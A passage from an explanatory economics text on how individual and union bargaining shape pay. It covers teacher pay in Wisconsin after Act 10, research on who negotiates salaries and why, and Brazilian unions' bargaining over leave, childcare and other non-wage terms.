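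The gap is small, but it matters more in teaching than in most jobs because similar teachers had earned nearly the same before the Act. It was about one and a half times what an extra year of seniority had been worth then. Biasi and Sarsons suggest that women could lose a full year's pay over a 35-year career. A steady gap of 1 percent would cost only about four months' pay over that time, so the gap would have to keep growing to cause a loss that large.

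The gap shows which teachers lost from individual pay, but it adds almost nothing to the overall spread. If three-quarters of teachers are women, the variance formula from the first section gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.01², or about 0.00002, while the variance of log pay among similar teachers was roughly 0.01 before the Act.

### Who asked for more

Biasi and Sarsons emailed a survey to 39,081 teachers in March 2020, and 3,156 replied. Among men, 30.6 percent had negotiated their pay when they started their current job, compared with 22.3 percent of women. For previous jobs, the figures were 37.9 and 29.5 percent. Women were also less likely to expect to negotiate their pay in future, but they were about as willing as men to negotiate over which classes they taught.

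Most teachers of both sexes had never negotiated their current starting salary. Some had taken their jobs before 2011, when there was little to negotiate, but the answers still suggest that districts often set individual salaries without negotiating. The Act had more effect on who could set pay than on how many teachers bargained over it. Teachers who answered the survey may have cared more about pay negotiations than those who did not, though they resembled the whole workforce in age and sex.

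Women who had not negotiated were 6.5 percentage points more likely than men to say they felt uncomfortable negotiating, after controlling for differences between districts and teachers. They scored as well as men on questions about reading other people's feelings, which Biasi and Sarsons used as a rough measure of bargaining skill. They were less likely to know what their colleagues earned, even though the state publishes teachers' salaries, but this gap in knowledge did not explain the difference in how often men and women negotiated.

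Women with a male superintendent were also 19 percent less likely than men to expect to negotiate their pay, while those with a female superintendent were as likely as men to do so. The gap therefore depends on the superintendent's sex. It cannot come from women's general willingness or ability to bargain, because it would then appear under superintendents of either sex.

Women who negotiated when they took their current job were also about 8 percentage points less likely than men to call the negotiation a success. Encouraging more women to negotiate might therefore close only part of the gap.

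The survey was anonymous, so Biasi and Sarsons could not check whether the people who negotiated earned more. Their rough calculation instead assumes that the whole 1 percent gap came from the 8 in 100 women who would have negotiated had they behaved like men. On that assumption, each of those women would have lost about 12 percent of her pay. This is an upper limit, because other causes may explain some of the gap.

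### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in teaching quality do not seem to explain the gap between men's and women's pay. Biasi and Sarsons measured quality by value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores after allowing for earlier results and family background. Women's value-added was slightly higher than men's, and taking it into account left the gap unchanged. After the old agreements ended, higher value-added was associated with higher pay among men but not among women.

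Men might also have got raises by moving or threatening to move. Women were only slightly less likely to change districts, and the gap was still 0.9 percent among teachers who never moved. But the records do not include offers that teachers turned down. The gap was larger in areas with more schools, where such offers are probably more common, so men may have used them more effectively. In the wage formula, men and women would then differ in fallback as well as in bargaining weight.

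According to the published abstract, demand for male teachers and the threat of moving could both make the gap worse, but neither is likely to be its main cause. If schools had paid men more because they are scarce in teaching, the gap should have been larger in elementary schools, where only about a fifth of teachers are men, but it was smaller there than in high schools. The gap was unusually large, at 2.3 percent, in schools with the highest share of boys, but too few teachers worked there to affect the overall result.

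Extra duties and working hours do not seem to explain the gap either. It remained when Biasi and Sarsons excluded teachers who coached sports teams. They also adjusted salaries for part-time work and still found a gap among teachers who had stayed in the records for at least four years both before and after the change.

### How much of the spread rewarded better teaching

If districts used their freedom to pay good teachers more, the wider spread partly reflects differences in output that the old schedules did not reward. Biasi tested this by comparing teachers' salaries with their value-added. Wisconsin's records linked teachers to pupils only by school and grade, not by class, so she estimated value-added from how results changed when teachers moved into or out of a school or grade. She tried the same method on New York City data that do identify classes, and found it less precise than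 the standard approach but not biased.

Before Act 10, value-added was unrelated to pay among teachers with the same experience and education. Afterwards, a teacher in a flexible-pay district whose value-added was one standard deviation higher earned about 0.5 percent more. The difference was 1.4 percent among teachers with less than ten years of experience. In seniority-pay districts, the difference was close to zero.

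No Wisconsin district calculated teachers' value-added, so administrators must have rewarded something related to it. Biasi said in the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021) that administrators looked for teachers with certain qualities, and superintendents she interviewed mentioned preparation, leadership and professional development.

The measured reward for quality is too small to explain much of the wider spread. Biasi and Sarsons report that the standard deviation of pay among similar teachers was $5,302 before the Act and rose by $670 afterwards. A premium of 0.5 percent is worth about $260. If teaching quality is unrelated to the other factors that affect pay, adding differences of that size would raise the standard deviation by less than $10. Value-added is an imprecise measure, so the true premium was probably larger, but even one five times as large would explain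 only about a quarter of the increase.

Other differences in pay must therefore have grown. They could reflect good work that test scores miss, better outside offers, success in bargaining or managers' preferences. Some of these are fairer reasons for a raise than others, and salary records alone do not show which ones caused the growth.

### Who moved, who left and how pupils did

Teachers began to change districts about twice as often after Act 10. In the four years before it, four teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton. In the next four years, ten did, all with above-average value-added, and their pay rose by an average of 16 percent. Five teachers moved the other way, all with below-average value-added, and got no significant raise. ("Average" here means the median.)

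The same pattern held across the state, though less clearly. Teachers with high value-added became more likely to move from seniority-pay to flexible-pay districts, and less likely to move the other way. Those who moved to flexible-pay districts gained about 4.5 percent in salary compared with similar teachers who had moved before the Act. Teachers with low value-added in flexible-pay districts became more likely to leave the state's public schools. In the year before they left, they earned 2.7 percent less than similar teachers who had left before the Act.

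Theory predicts this behaviour when a worker like C, who could earn more alone, gets the chance to leave a flat pay scale. When low-paid teachers leave, pay among those who remain can look more equal, as it can after job losses.

Flexible-pay districts ended up with better teachers. In the first version of her study, Biasi estimated that value-added rose by 0.11 standard deviations compared with seniority-pay districts, with about 60 percent of the rise due to changes in who taught there and 40 percent to greater effort. The published version, Biasi (2021), uses the expiry dates of old agreements and again finds that flexible pay raised good teachers' salaries and pupils' results. In the Education Next article, Biasi reports that pupils' test scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations over five years compared with seniority-pay districts.

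Some of this gain came at other districts' expense, because a good teacher who moves to Appleton no longer teaches in Oshkosh. Biasi modelled the teachers' labour market to see what would happen if every district rewarded quality. In the model, the workforce improved much less, because teachers had less reason to move and only the departure of weaker teachers raised the average. Biasi assumed that flexible pay does not change effort or attract different people into teaching, so the model may omit other gains.

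The statewide effect on pupils is less settled. Biasi and Sandholtz find that test scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations within four years of an agreement's end, mainly because poorer pupils improved. This estimate includes the effects of weaker unions and lower benefit costs as well as individual pay. The Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group critical of the law, cites an earlier working paper by the economist E. Jason Baron. He found that Act 10 lowered scores in mathematics and science, largely because many experienced teachers left. Baron studied the short run, so both results could be right if scores fell at first because teachers retired and then rose later.

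The evidence is also mixed on which pupils benefit. Biasi, Chao Fu and John Stromme conclude that flexible pay could reduce disadvantaged pupils' access to good teachers, because districts with small budgets cannot match the salaries that richer ones offer. They calculate that extra state money for bonuses in poorer districts could prevent this. Biasi and Sandholtz, however, report gains for poorer pupils, which suggests that the problem has not outweighed the benefits so far.

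### A return to pay scales

In *Teacher Compensation Practices When Collective Bargaining Disappears*, Kimball, Milanowski and colleagues (2025) revisited 25 districts that had made large changes to teachers' pay after Act 10. By the autumn of 2024, most had largely gone back to a traditional schedule, with experience again the main basis for raises. The share with performance-based pay had fallen from 47 to 12 percent, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New UW–Madison Report Finds Wisconsin School Districts Rejecting Teacher Performance Pay*. Biasi had instead expected districts with seniority pay to switch once they saw good teachers leaving.

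Unions had not regained the right to negotiate these schedules, so the districts must have had their own reasons for using them. Administrators said that teachers preferred a schedule, that individual pay took too much work, and that flexibility had led to inequities. Many principals were unable or unwilling to tell some teachers that others were better. One district leader said that performance pay "was pitting teacher against teacher". Some districts also worried that unusual pay systems put them at a disadvantage in competing with neighbouring districts for staff.

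Employers may therefore choose fairly uniform pay even when no union requires it, which would limit how far pay spreads out after collective bargaining ends. However, most of the 25 districts pay new teachers more in subjects with shortages, such as mathematics, science and special education. Kimball and colleagues chose districts that had made unusually large changes, and most were small, so other districts may have behaved differently. Most research on teachers' pay after Act 10 ends in 2015 or 2016, too early to show whether the wider gaps lasted.

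### Individual contracts in other countries

Swedish public schools introduced individual pay bargaining for teachers in the mid-1990s, while collective agreements continued to cover most workers in the country. Biasi cites a 2018 study of the change by the economist Alexander Willén. Unlike Act 10, the Swedish reform did not lead to pay differences between more and less effective teachers. It also had no effect on the make-up of the workforce or pupils' results. Whether individual bargaining rewards good work therefore depends on whether employers can recognise it, have money to pay for it and are willing to treat colleagues differently.

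New Zealand and Australia allowed individual contracts well beyond teaching. New Zealand's Employment Contracts Act of 1991 ended a national system of awards that had set minimum pay by occupation and industry. It let employers and workers choose between individual and collective contracts. Australian employers could offer individual workplace agreements from 1997 until 2008. Employers could make signing one a condition of employment, which is closer to wage posting than to bargaining.

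Both reforms are harder to evaluate than Act 10. New Zealand changed the law for the whole country, so there was no unaffected group of workers for comparison, and the change coincided with high unemployment and cuts to welfare benefits. In Australia, employers decided who would get an individual agreement, so selection could distort any comparison with workers under collective agreements.

Wisconsin's results may not carry over to private firms, because the state limits how much school districts can raise from local taxes and state aid. A raise for one teacher therefore usually leaves less money for others. This makes Act 10 a good test of how a fairly fixed sum is divided when the union no longer negotiates the division. In a profitable private company, ending a union scale could also change workers' total pay, and higher profits could allow some workers to gain without others losing.

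## Surveys and experiments on who gains from bargaining alone

Wisconsin's salary records show little about how each teacher's pay was set. Other researchers have asked workers and employers about pay negotiations or run experiments. Their work is most useful for explaining why people differ in bargaining weight, the b in the wage formula. Some people win a small share of the gains because they don't ask or because they argue badly. Others don't know what the employer could pay, or face an employer who responds less generously to them than to others.

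### Who bargains in the United States

Hall and Krueger surveyed people by telephone in the summer of 2008. They used the answers of 1,435 people who had started their current or latest job within the past ten years to estimate how likely different kinds of worker were to have bargained over pay. Their reference case is a 40-year-old man with a high-school education who works full time for a private employer and does not belong to a union. Most rows of the table change one of his traits, and the last two change several.

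| Kind of worker | Bargained over pay | Knew the exact pay before the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 33% | 23% |
| Woman | 25% | 23% |
| Did not finish high school | 29% | 20% |
| College graduate | 45% | 15% |
| Professional degree | 60% | 14% |
| Union member | 14% | 37% |
| Government employee | 16% | 37% |
| Highly educated worker who solves problems and uses advanced mathematics | 87% | 17% |
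| Union member in physical, repetitive work | 6% | 57% |

Bargaining is most common among highly educated people, who tend to earn more anyway. If bargaining raises their pay, it widens the pay gap between them and other workers as well as the gaps among themselves. Bargaining rates differ less between men and women than between education levels. Black and Latino workers were more likely to bargain than the reference case, at about 45 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

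These figures have several weaknesses. Only 17.9 percent of the people the survey aimed to reach took part, and some had to remember a conversation from ten years earlier. A worker whose employer made a generous first offer to avoid haggling would have said that no bargaining took place. The survey also counts workers rather than hires. People in jobs with high turnover bargain less, so Hall and Krueger think that well under a third of all hires involve bargaining.

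An earlier version of the study, Hall and Krueger (2010), *Evidence on the Determinants of the Choice between Wage Posting and Wage Bargaining*, also compared the spread of pay. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of hourly pay was $23 wider among people who had bargained than among those who had not. Much of this difference arises because highly educated people, whose pay varies more anyway, are more likely to bargain. For white men with a high-school education, the difference was only about $10 and could be due to chance. Bargaining may not have caused even that difference, because employers have more reason to negotiate when applicants differ in ways that a job advertisement cannot specify.

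### How far employers will vary an offer

Caldwell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking employers about applicants they considered equally good. The ifo Institute, a German research body that regularly surveys companies, sent the questions to personnel directors and senior managers in 2021 and 2022. About half replied, and 772 firms gave complete answers.

Caldwell and colleagues' main question to firms was how much more, at most, a new recruit could get than the fixed pay the firm would offer on "qualification/fit" alone. They treated a firm that answered "0%" for a group of workers as not bargaining with that group. They also asked how much the firm would raise the pay of an employee with an outside offer, without changing the person's tasks. Both questions hold output in the formula fixed and let fallback and bargaining weight vary.

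Caldwell and colleagues had discussed the wording with more than 100 personnel specialists. They also compared answers from the 37 firms where more than one person had replied, and these largely agreed. Answers matched public data where available and were consistent with what the firms' workers reported. These checks suggest that managers described their policies accurately, but they don't show whether managers judged applicants' productivity correctly.

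They also asked managers to imagine ten candidates with the same qualifications and fit, but with different salary expectations and offers from other companies.

| Group of new recruits | Firms that bargain with them | Expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten final offers |
|---|---|---|
| People entering the labour market | 55% | 3% |
| Experienced staff below management | 85% | 5% |
| Managers | 95% | 10% |

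These gaps are small compared with the overall spread of pay. If ten offers with a range of 5 percent follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.6 percent. That gives a variance of log wages of about 0.0003, compared with 0.21 for Germany as a whole. The calculation covers only starting pay for one job at one firm, so it leaves out later raises and any bargaining advantage that workers carry between employers. But it suggests that unequal bargaining matters more for fairness between similar people than for national wage inequality.

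Larger and more productive firms were no more likely to bargain. Firms with a collective agreement were less willing to vary pay, even for managers, whom agreements usually exclude. Firms were most flexible about jobs they struggled to fill, as the theory predicts, because the employer's fallback is then an empty post.

### Colleagues who ask and colleagues who don't

Caldwell and colleagues also surveyed workers to see who uses this flexibility. Germany's Institute for Employment Research invited 135,000 full-time employees in 2022. About 11 percent responded, and the analysis includes 9,756 of them, mostly from firms in the employer survey. Caldwell and colleagues linked the answers to social security records of pay and past jobs.

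In 57 percent of recent cases, the worker stated a salary expectation before the employer named a figure. After the first offer, about a third of workers asked for more, and roughly half of those got a better offer. Even so, 44 percent of firms said that differences in first offers mattered at least as much as the negotiation that followed.

The next table uses figures from Caldwell and colleagues to compare people in the same occupation and workplace, after adjusting for age, experience and education. The last row comes from a hypothetical job application, in which workers saw an advertisement with a salary range, given as a percentage of their current pay, and said what they would ask for.

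| Difference in percentage points | Workers who could easily find a better job, against those who could not | Workers willing to take risks, against others | Women, against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a raise in the past six months (average 36%) | +9.0 | +7.9 | −5.8 |
| Asked for a raise and got one (average 28%) | +7.7 | +8.5 | −6.4 |
| Got a raise without asking (average 32%) | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
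| Would ask for more than the top of the advertised range (average 11%) | −0.2 | +2.5 | −5.7 |

Asking itself seems to matter. If the workers who asked more often were simply more productive, employers should also have given them more unprompted raises, but the third row shows no clear difference in those. Workers who negotiated less over base pay did not make up for it elsewhere, such as by negotiating more over holidays or training.

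Women asked for raises less often than men, which probably explains most of the difference in raises received. Of the workers who asked, 78 percent got a raise. At that rate, the 5.8-point difference in asking would produce a 4.5-point difference in raises, but the actual difference was 6.4 points. Women may therefore also have succeeded less often when they asked, although the remaining 1.9 points are few enough to be due to chance.

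Bargaining habits may also explain part of what economists usually count as skill. Some people earn more than their colleagues at every firm they join. Caldwell and colleagues found that these people were more likely to have negotiated when they joined their current firm, and that they named higher figures relative to their current pay in the imaginary application. How much of their higher pay comes from bargaining is unknown, but studies that remove lasting differences between workers, as several of the union studies do, may also remove some of the effects of individual bargaining.

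### When unequal asking becomes unequal pay

At firms that did not bargain with their group of employees, women in the survey earned about the same as men in the same occupation and workplace. At firms that did, women earned about 5 percent less. Adjusting for hours worked hardly changed this. The estimate for firms that did not bargain is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of firm is smaller with other samples and definitions of pay, and is 3 percentage points in the published summary by Caldwell and colleagues.

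Before adjusting for occupation and workplace, the gender pay gap was about 9 points both at firms that bargained over pay and at firms that didn't. At the firms that didn't bargain, men and women with similar jobs earned similar amounts, but men more often had the better-paid jobs. A ban on individual bargaining could therefore make pay within each job more equal and still leave a firm's overall gap almost unchanged.

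The firms also chose whether to bargain, and Caldwell and colleagues observed them only once. Bargaining firms may differ in other ways that affect women's pay, such as how they decide on promotions. The stronger evidence from Act 10 points to a much smaller gap. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that their estimate is larger because their study covers private firms.

### Willingness to ask

The German results show that people differ in how often they ask, but not whether this is a fixed trait. *Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?* (Leibbrandt and List, 2015) tested this by randomly assigning nearly 2,500 job seekers to jobs with different contract terms. Some were told that the wage was negotiable, while others were not told whether it was.

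When the employer did not say that pay was negotiable, men were more likely to negotiate for a higher wage, and women were more likely to signal that they would accept a lower one. Both differences disappeared when the employer said that it was. Much of the difference in what men and women asked for therefore came from how they interpreted unclear rules. Men, unlike women, also preferred jobs where the rules for setting pay were ambiguous, so unclear rules affected who applied as well as what applicants asked for.

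Because Leibbrandt and List assigned the terms at random, the change in behaviour must have come from the terms. However, their main results concern who negotiates and who applies, not how much the negotiators win. Permission to negotiate may also lead men and women to ask equally often but not for equal amounts. In the imaginary German application, for instance, nearly everyone named a figure, but women named lower ones.

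In the German data, attitudes to risk also affect whether people ask for more, but they explain little of the difference between men and women. When Caldwell and colleagues controlled for both risk tolerance and outside options, the difference in bargaining between men and women shrank by at most 15 percent.

### Knowing what to ask for

People may also ask for too little because they don't know what others get. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied this on Hired.com, a recruitment website for engineers. Each candidate had to post the salary they wanted. Companies saw this figure and the candidate's résumé, and named a salary before meeting the candidate. If a company hired the candidate, the site also recorded the final salary.

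The data cover more than 110,000 candidates. Women asked for 2.9 percent less than men with similar résumés. Companies' first bids to women were 2.2 percent lower, and their final offers were 1.4 percent lower. The differences in bids and final offers disappeared once Roussille also took account of what candidates had asked for.

Women might have asked for less because they correctly expected less, so that pattern alone does not prove that higher requests would lead to higher pay. A 2018 change to the website provides a better test. According to Roussille, the site began to fill in the desired salary box, which had been empty, with the median salary on the market. MIT, where she works, reports that the difference between men's and women's requests then fell to zero.

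Roussille attributes the original difference largely to a lack of information. But candidates can also infer from a number already in the box that it is reasonable to ask for, and leaving it there takes no courage. The change could therefore have made people more willing to ask as well as better informed. The German scenario gives some support to the idea that willingness matters, because women there still asked for less after everyone had seen the same salary range, which, unlike a single suggested figure, left people to decide where in it they belonged.

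The website's users were also unusual because they were candidates for well-paid engineering jobs and all had to name a salary. In most other jobs, a worker can avoid discussing pay.

### Skill, and judging when to negotiate

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018) tested the advice that everyone should ask for higher pay more often because asking benefits those who already do it. They ran the experiment in a laboratory at Stanford University with 292 students, half playing workers and half playing firms.

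Each worker and firm divided a sum of money. Each side's contribution depended on how well it had done in a short task. If a worker contributed $15 and a firm $25, for example, they had $40 to divide, and the computer suggested a wage for the worker of $11, $13, $15 or $17, chosen at random. In one version of the experiment, workers could accept the suggested wage or negotiate by anonymous chat for three minutes. In the other, they had to negotiate. If the two sides failed to agree, the worker got the suggested wage minus $5, and the firm also lost $5.

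When women had a choice, they negotiated 66 percent of the time. They got more than the suggested wage in 74 percent of these negotiations and less in 13 percent, with an average gain of $1.45. Because the women chose when to negotiate, these results don't show whether they would also have gained by negotiating the rest of the time.

The version without a choice shows that this is wrong. Women who always had to negotiate gained no more often than women who could choose, but they lost money in 33 percent of rounds, compared with 9 percent for women with a choice. Women who could choose had mostly avoided the negotiations likely to lose them money. They negotiated 88 percent of the time when the suggested wage was below what they had contributed, but only 44 percent of the time when it was equal or higher. A worker who has contributed $15 and can have $17 for certain has no obvious argument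 for more.

The extra losses came from workers agreeing to less than the suggested wage. The worker in the example might settle for $15, which is $2 less than the suggestion, for fear of ending up with $12. Failed talks did not cause the extra losses, since they were no more common when negotiation was compulsory.

Exley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 398 people at the University of Pittsburgh. Results for men were similar to those for women, and men were no better at judging when to negotiate. This is evidence against the idea that women earn less because they bargain less skilfully. People of the same sex can still differ a great deal in skill.

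The result also depends on the $5 penalty. If workers could always fall back on the suggested wage, negotiating every time could never hurt them. Many real requests for a raise are probably closer to that case, although some employers withdraw offers or hold a request against the person who made it. The experiment was also designed to exclude several causes of unequal pay. Participants knew what they had contributed, knew that they could negotiate, and did not know who they were negotiating with.

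### Fallback

A good alternative raises pay both directly and by making people more likely to bargain. In the American survey, a man with the reference traits had a 46 percent chance of bargaining if he could have kept his previous job, and 24 percent if he could not. Workers who could have kept their previous jobs also earned $2.07 an hour more than similar workers who could not. Part of that difference may reflect ability, since employers try harder to keep good workers.

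People can benefit from an outside offer without accepting it. Of the German workers who had received one in the previous six months, only 9 percent changed firms. Among those who stayed, 13 percent used the offer to get a raise.

A worker's previous employer also affects their pay. Caldwell and colleagues compared coworkers in the same occupation who had come from different firms. At firms that bargained, someone whose previous employer paid 10 percent more than other firms for similar workers started on about 2.3 percent more than their coworkers. At firms that didn't bargain, the difference was 0.9 percent. Over time, it shrank to about 0.5 percent at firms that bargained and almost nothing at the others. If people from high-paying firms were simply better workers, the advantage should have been about as large at both kinds of firm. So bargaining lets workers who were lucky enough to have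 a high-paying employer carry some of that advantage into their next job.

Having good alternatives is easy to confuse with asking for more, because Caldwell and colleagues measured workers' own opinions of how easily they could find a better job. These opinions correlate with more objective measures, but some people underestimate their alternatives. In the hypothetical job application, workers who thought they had good alternatives did not name higher figures than others. This suggests that they do better in real negotiations because they have more leverage, not because they habitually ask for more.

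### How the other side treats the person asking

Employers might also respond differently to the same request from different people. This is harder to measure than differences in asking, because salary data rarely include refused requests. In Wisconsin, the link between the pay gap and the superintendent's sex suggests that employers' treatment matters. On Hired.com, by contrast, women got slightly more bids than men with similar résumés and were as likely to receive a final offer after an interview. Companies there bid on a stated salary before meeting candidates, which may leave less room for personal reactions.

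Many earlier experiments had found that people dislike women who negotiate, which is one reason Exley and colleagues kept their participants anonymous. Caldwell and colleagues could not tell why firms granted some requests and refused others, so they could not determine how common this reaction is.

Employers may also pass on unequal treatment by earlier employers. In the American survey, 47 percent of workers said their employer had learned what they earned before making an offer. Germany and most American states now forbid employers to ask applicants about their previous pay. Most employers instead ask what applicants expect to earn, and people who know little about the market may base their answer on their current salary.

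### What a better representative could change

A representative who negotiated for a worker would affect these causes to different degrees.

| Cause of unequal outcomes | What a good representative could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to ask | Ask every time it is worthwhile | Clients who tell the representative to accept too little |
| Skill | Argue equally well for every client | Differences between representatives |
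| Information | Learn what similar people earn | Facts that only the employer knows |
| Fallback | Find alternatives the client had overlooked | Real differences in other jobs, savings and family duties |
| Treatment by the other side | Hide the client's identity and past pay at first | Prejudice once the employer knows who the client is |

Differences in output would also remain. In the three-worker firm from the theory section, giving every worker the same bargaining weight reduced the ratio of C's pay to A's only from 2.0 to 1.63, and giving them equally good representatives would have the same effect.

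Representation narrows the pay gap substantially only if it replaces the clients' own unequal abilities, as when an agent conducts the whole negotiation instead of merely advising. Equal help added to those abilities is not enough. If each representative added 0.2 to the client's own weight, A would earn 76, B 100 and C 148, so C would still earn 1.95 times as much as A. If only C had a representative, the gap would widen, as it did when only C's occupation had a union. AI negotiators of unequal quality could have the same effect.

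Some of the gains to individuals might also disappear once everyone had a representative. Employers use applicants' salary expectations as a sign of what other firms would pay. If every applicant's representative named an equally ambitious figure, employers would learn little from those figures. They might then ask for proof of other offers, which would make applicants' fallback more important, or post a single wage for everyone.

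## What unions seek beyond wages, and for whom

Unions bargain over leave, working hours, safety and childcare as well as pay. Their members value these things differently, so a union has to choose whose priorities to press, and an AI delegate bargaining for a group would face the same choice.

Suppose Rosa and Paulo each earn 100, and their employer will spend a fixed sum on improving their jobs. Rosa has a young child, so she values longer leave as much as a raise of 20, and better safety equipment as much as a raise of 4. Paulo works with dangerous machines, so he values the equipment at 20 and the leave at 4.

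| What the union wins | Wage of each | Worth of the job to Rosa | Worth of the job to Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raise of 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Longer leave | 100 | 120 | 104 |
| Better safety equipment | 100 | 104 | 120 |
| Half of each improvement | 100 | 112 | 112 |

Rosa and Paulo earn the same in every row, so every measure of wage spread shows equality. But if the union wins only leave, Rosa's job is worth 16 more to her than Paulo's is to him. The last row is better for both than a raise, but the union will choose it only if it knows what each wants.

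If they bargained separately, Rosa could ask for leave and Paulo for safety, and each might do even better. But this works only for terms an employer can vary from person to person, unlike a machine guard, which protects everyone who uses the machine.

### What a non-wage term is worth

*Union Bargaining Power and the Amenity-Wage Tradeoff* (Lagos, 2024) infers how much workers value benefits from where people in Brazil chose to work. Surveys that ask people how much pay they would give up for a benefit usually cover only a few benefits. An online registry holds every Brazilian collective agreement since 2009 and sorts the clauses into 137 types. Only 5.5 percent of the clauses in single-firm agreements concern wage floors and adjustments.

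Lagos first ranked workplaces with a method called PageRank. A workplace ranks highly if it attracts many workers, especially from other highly ranked workplaces, and loses few. He then measured how much more each workplace paid than others would pay the same people. Finally, he looked at how changes in a workplace's rank between 2007–11 and 2012–16 were related to changes in its pay and in its agreement. The model is

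V = αψ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …,

where V is the value of working there, ψ is the workplace's pay premium and each A is the number of clauses of one kind. The worth of one extra clause, expressed as a raise, is its β divided by α. For leave, β is 0.017 and α is 0.214, so a leave clause is worth about as much as a raise of 8 log points. A clause on bonuses is worth about 3, and one on help with food, childcare or transport about 2.

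Lagos estimates the value of injury clauses to workers at −6.4 log points. Workers presumably do not dislike protection from injury, and Lagos suggests that the estimate is negative because unions negotiate these clauses where the work is already dangerous. The results also depend on how finely he sorts the clauses. The values look plausible with 24 groups, but with all 137 types they range from −36 to 84 log points, which he considers unreasonable.

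*The Value of Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining*, by Arold, Ash and colleagues (2025), estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rights an agreement gives workers is worth about 5.7 percent of wages.

Lagos found that workplaces with higher pay also tended to have more valuable non-wage terms, so wage figures alone understate the differences between good and bad jobs. However, his method gives each clause a single value for all workers. It can show that leave is worth a lot on average, but not which workers value it most. Expressing that value as a raise also assumes that people would trade the term for money, and moral aims may have no monetary equivalent.

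### A union federation puts women first

*Collective Bargaining for Women* (Corradini, Lagos and Sharma, 2023) studies what happened when union leaders in Brazil gave more weight to women's priorities. The Central Única dos Trabalhadores (CUT), the country's largest union federation, represents about 30 percent of its organised workers. In 2015 the CUT reserved half the seats on its state and national boards for women, whose share of the national board rose from 35 to 50 percent. It also adopted a bargaining plan with a 14-page section on equality at work. The plan called for flexible hours, universal childcare and six months of paid maternity leave instead of the legal 120 days.

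The member unions, not the federation, negotiate agreements, and the quota did not apply to them. Women's share of seats on the member unions' boards rose by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 23 percent. The reform also gave unions no new power over employers, so it comes close to isolating the effect of a change in their priorities.

Brazilian law makes the comparison easier because it assigns one union to each industry or occupation in an area, and neither workers nor employers can choose another or opt out of its agreements. Corradini and colleagues followed about 90,000 workplace-union pairs from 2012 to 2017. In 21 percent of them, the union belonged to CUT in 2012. The researchers compared changes in those pairs' agreements with changes in the other pairs' agreements, allowing for separate trends in each industry and area. Classifying unions by their 2012 affiliation kept any that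 joined or left CUT because of the reform from distorting the results.

To find which terms women valued more than men did, Corradini and colleagues ranked workplaces separately by women's and men's job moves, then looked for the clauses that best predicted the difference between the two rankings. Women put more weight on leave, childcare, maternity protection and changes to the working day, while men put more weight on profit-sharing, hazard pay, life insurance and safety. At least one result was odd. Clauses about the "female workforce" were classed as valued by men, perhaps because some of them bar women from certain tasks.

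They used sector-wide agreements to identify the terms women value, and then tested the reform's effect on single-firm agreements. If they had used single-firm agreements for both steps, they might have classed a term as valuable to women merely because it appeared at firms that women joined after the reform.

### Which terms improved

Before 2015, the number of clauses that women valued more followed similar trends in both groups of agreements. It then rose 19 percent more under CUT unions. Clauses on leave and childcare made up about three-quarters of the gain.

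The share of mothers who took more than 120 days of leave also rose by 14 percent, and they were no less likely to return to their employer. Women's share of managers rose by 2 percent.

The gains were largest where women were a small share of the workforce or of the union's leaders. The median-voter account, in which unions follow the majority of their members, would predict the opposite. That account better fits the period before the reform, when the number of clauses women valued began to rise only at workplaces where more than half the staff were women. Terms also improved under unions that had gained no new female leaders, so the federation's agenda seems to have mattered more than who sat on the local board.

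To see whether women cared about the clauses, Corradini and colleagues looked at whether women stayed in the affected jobs and sought them out. The reform raised the share of women still with their employer after two years by 1.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 71 percent, mainly because fewer left for other employers, not because firms dismissed fewer people. Women's share of workers in their first three months, which they used as a rough sign of who was applying, rose by 0.6 points. These effects are modest, but many workers may not have known about the new terms.

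They also estimated the gain in women's welfare, and the figure they trust most is 3.8 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for men. Only about a quarter of the women's gain comes from a shift towards workplaces with CUT unions. The rest comes from women's earnings becoming more concentrated at some of the other employers, which Brazil's 2014–16 recession could also have caused. The figures on staying are better evidence because they compare workplaces with and without CUT unions in the same years.

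### Whether men or employers paid for it

If the union had only moved benefits from men to women, men's terms or pay should have worsened. The share of clauses that men valued more fell by 0.3 percentage points, from 14 percent, but the number of these clauses did not fall. Work injuries did not rise. Men also became 1.0 percentage point more likely to stay, which suggests that their jobs had not become worse.

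Corradini and colleagues found no clear sign that women's pay fell to cover the cost of the new terms. Pay did not clearly change for men or women, and they can rule out a fall of more than about 0.8 percent for established staff or 1.3 percent for new staff. The percentage raises written into the agreements did not shrink either. Employment held steady, and affected workplaces were no more likely to close. Profits did not clearly decline among the smaller group of firms with published accounts.

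Corradini and colleagues suggest three explanations. Men may have lost something not recorded in the data but stayed because they could not get it elsewhere. Unions may have conveyed their members' wishes poorly and so missed terms that cost employers little. Or neither side may have thought of terms that would benefit both. The evidence on men staying favours the last two. The published version of the study, Corradini, Lagos and Sharma (2025), adds that turnover and absenteeism fell, which would have saved employers money.

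The reform therefore narrowed a gap between men and women, but wage data would not have shown this because the difference in their pay stayed the same. The reform also took little from other workers because women's wishes had been neglected. A union that already knew its members' priorities and met them as well as it could would have to take more from one group to give to another.

### What unions do with more power

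Lagos's study of a 2012 Brazilian court ruling shows how unions divide their gains between pay and other terms when they become stronger. Most agreements in Brazil last 12 months. Before the ruling, their terms lapsed on expiry, which employers could use to pressure unions. During nearly eight months of talks with journalists in São Paulo, for example, employers stopped paying double wages for work trips, and the new agreement left that bonus out.

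In September 2012 Brazil's highest labour court unexpectedly ruled that the terms of an expired collective agreement would stay in force until the two sides signed a new one. Workers could now keep their existing terms while talks continued, which strengthened their bargaining position. But the ruling helped immediately only where an agreement was still in force. Lagos compared those workplaces with others that also bargained regularly but happened to have no agreement at that moment, often because talks had run late.

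Late talks might indicate a weak union, which would bias the comparison. However, pay and clauses followed similar trends in both groups before the ruling. Lagos also found gains when he used the speed of earlier negotiations to predict which workplaces would benefit.

| Effect of the ruling | Wages, log points | Value of other terms, log points |
|---|---|---|
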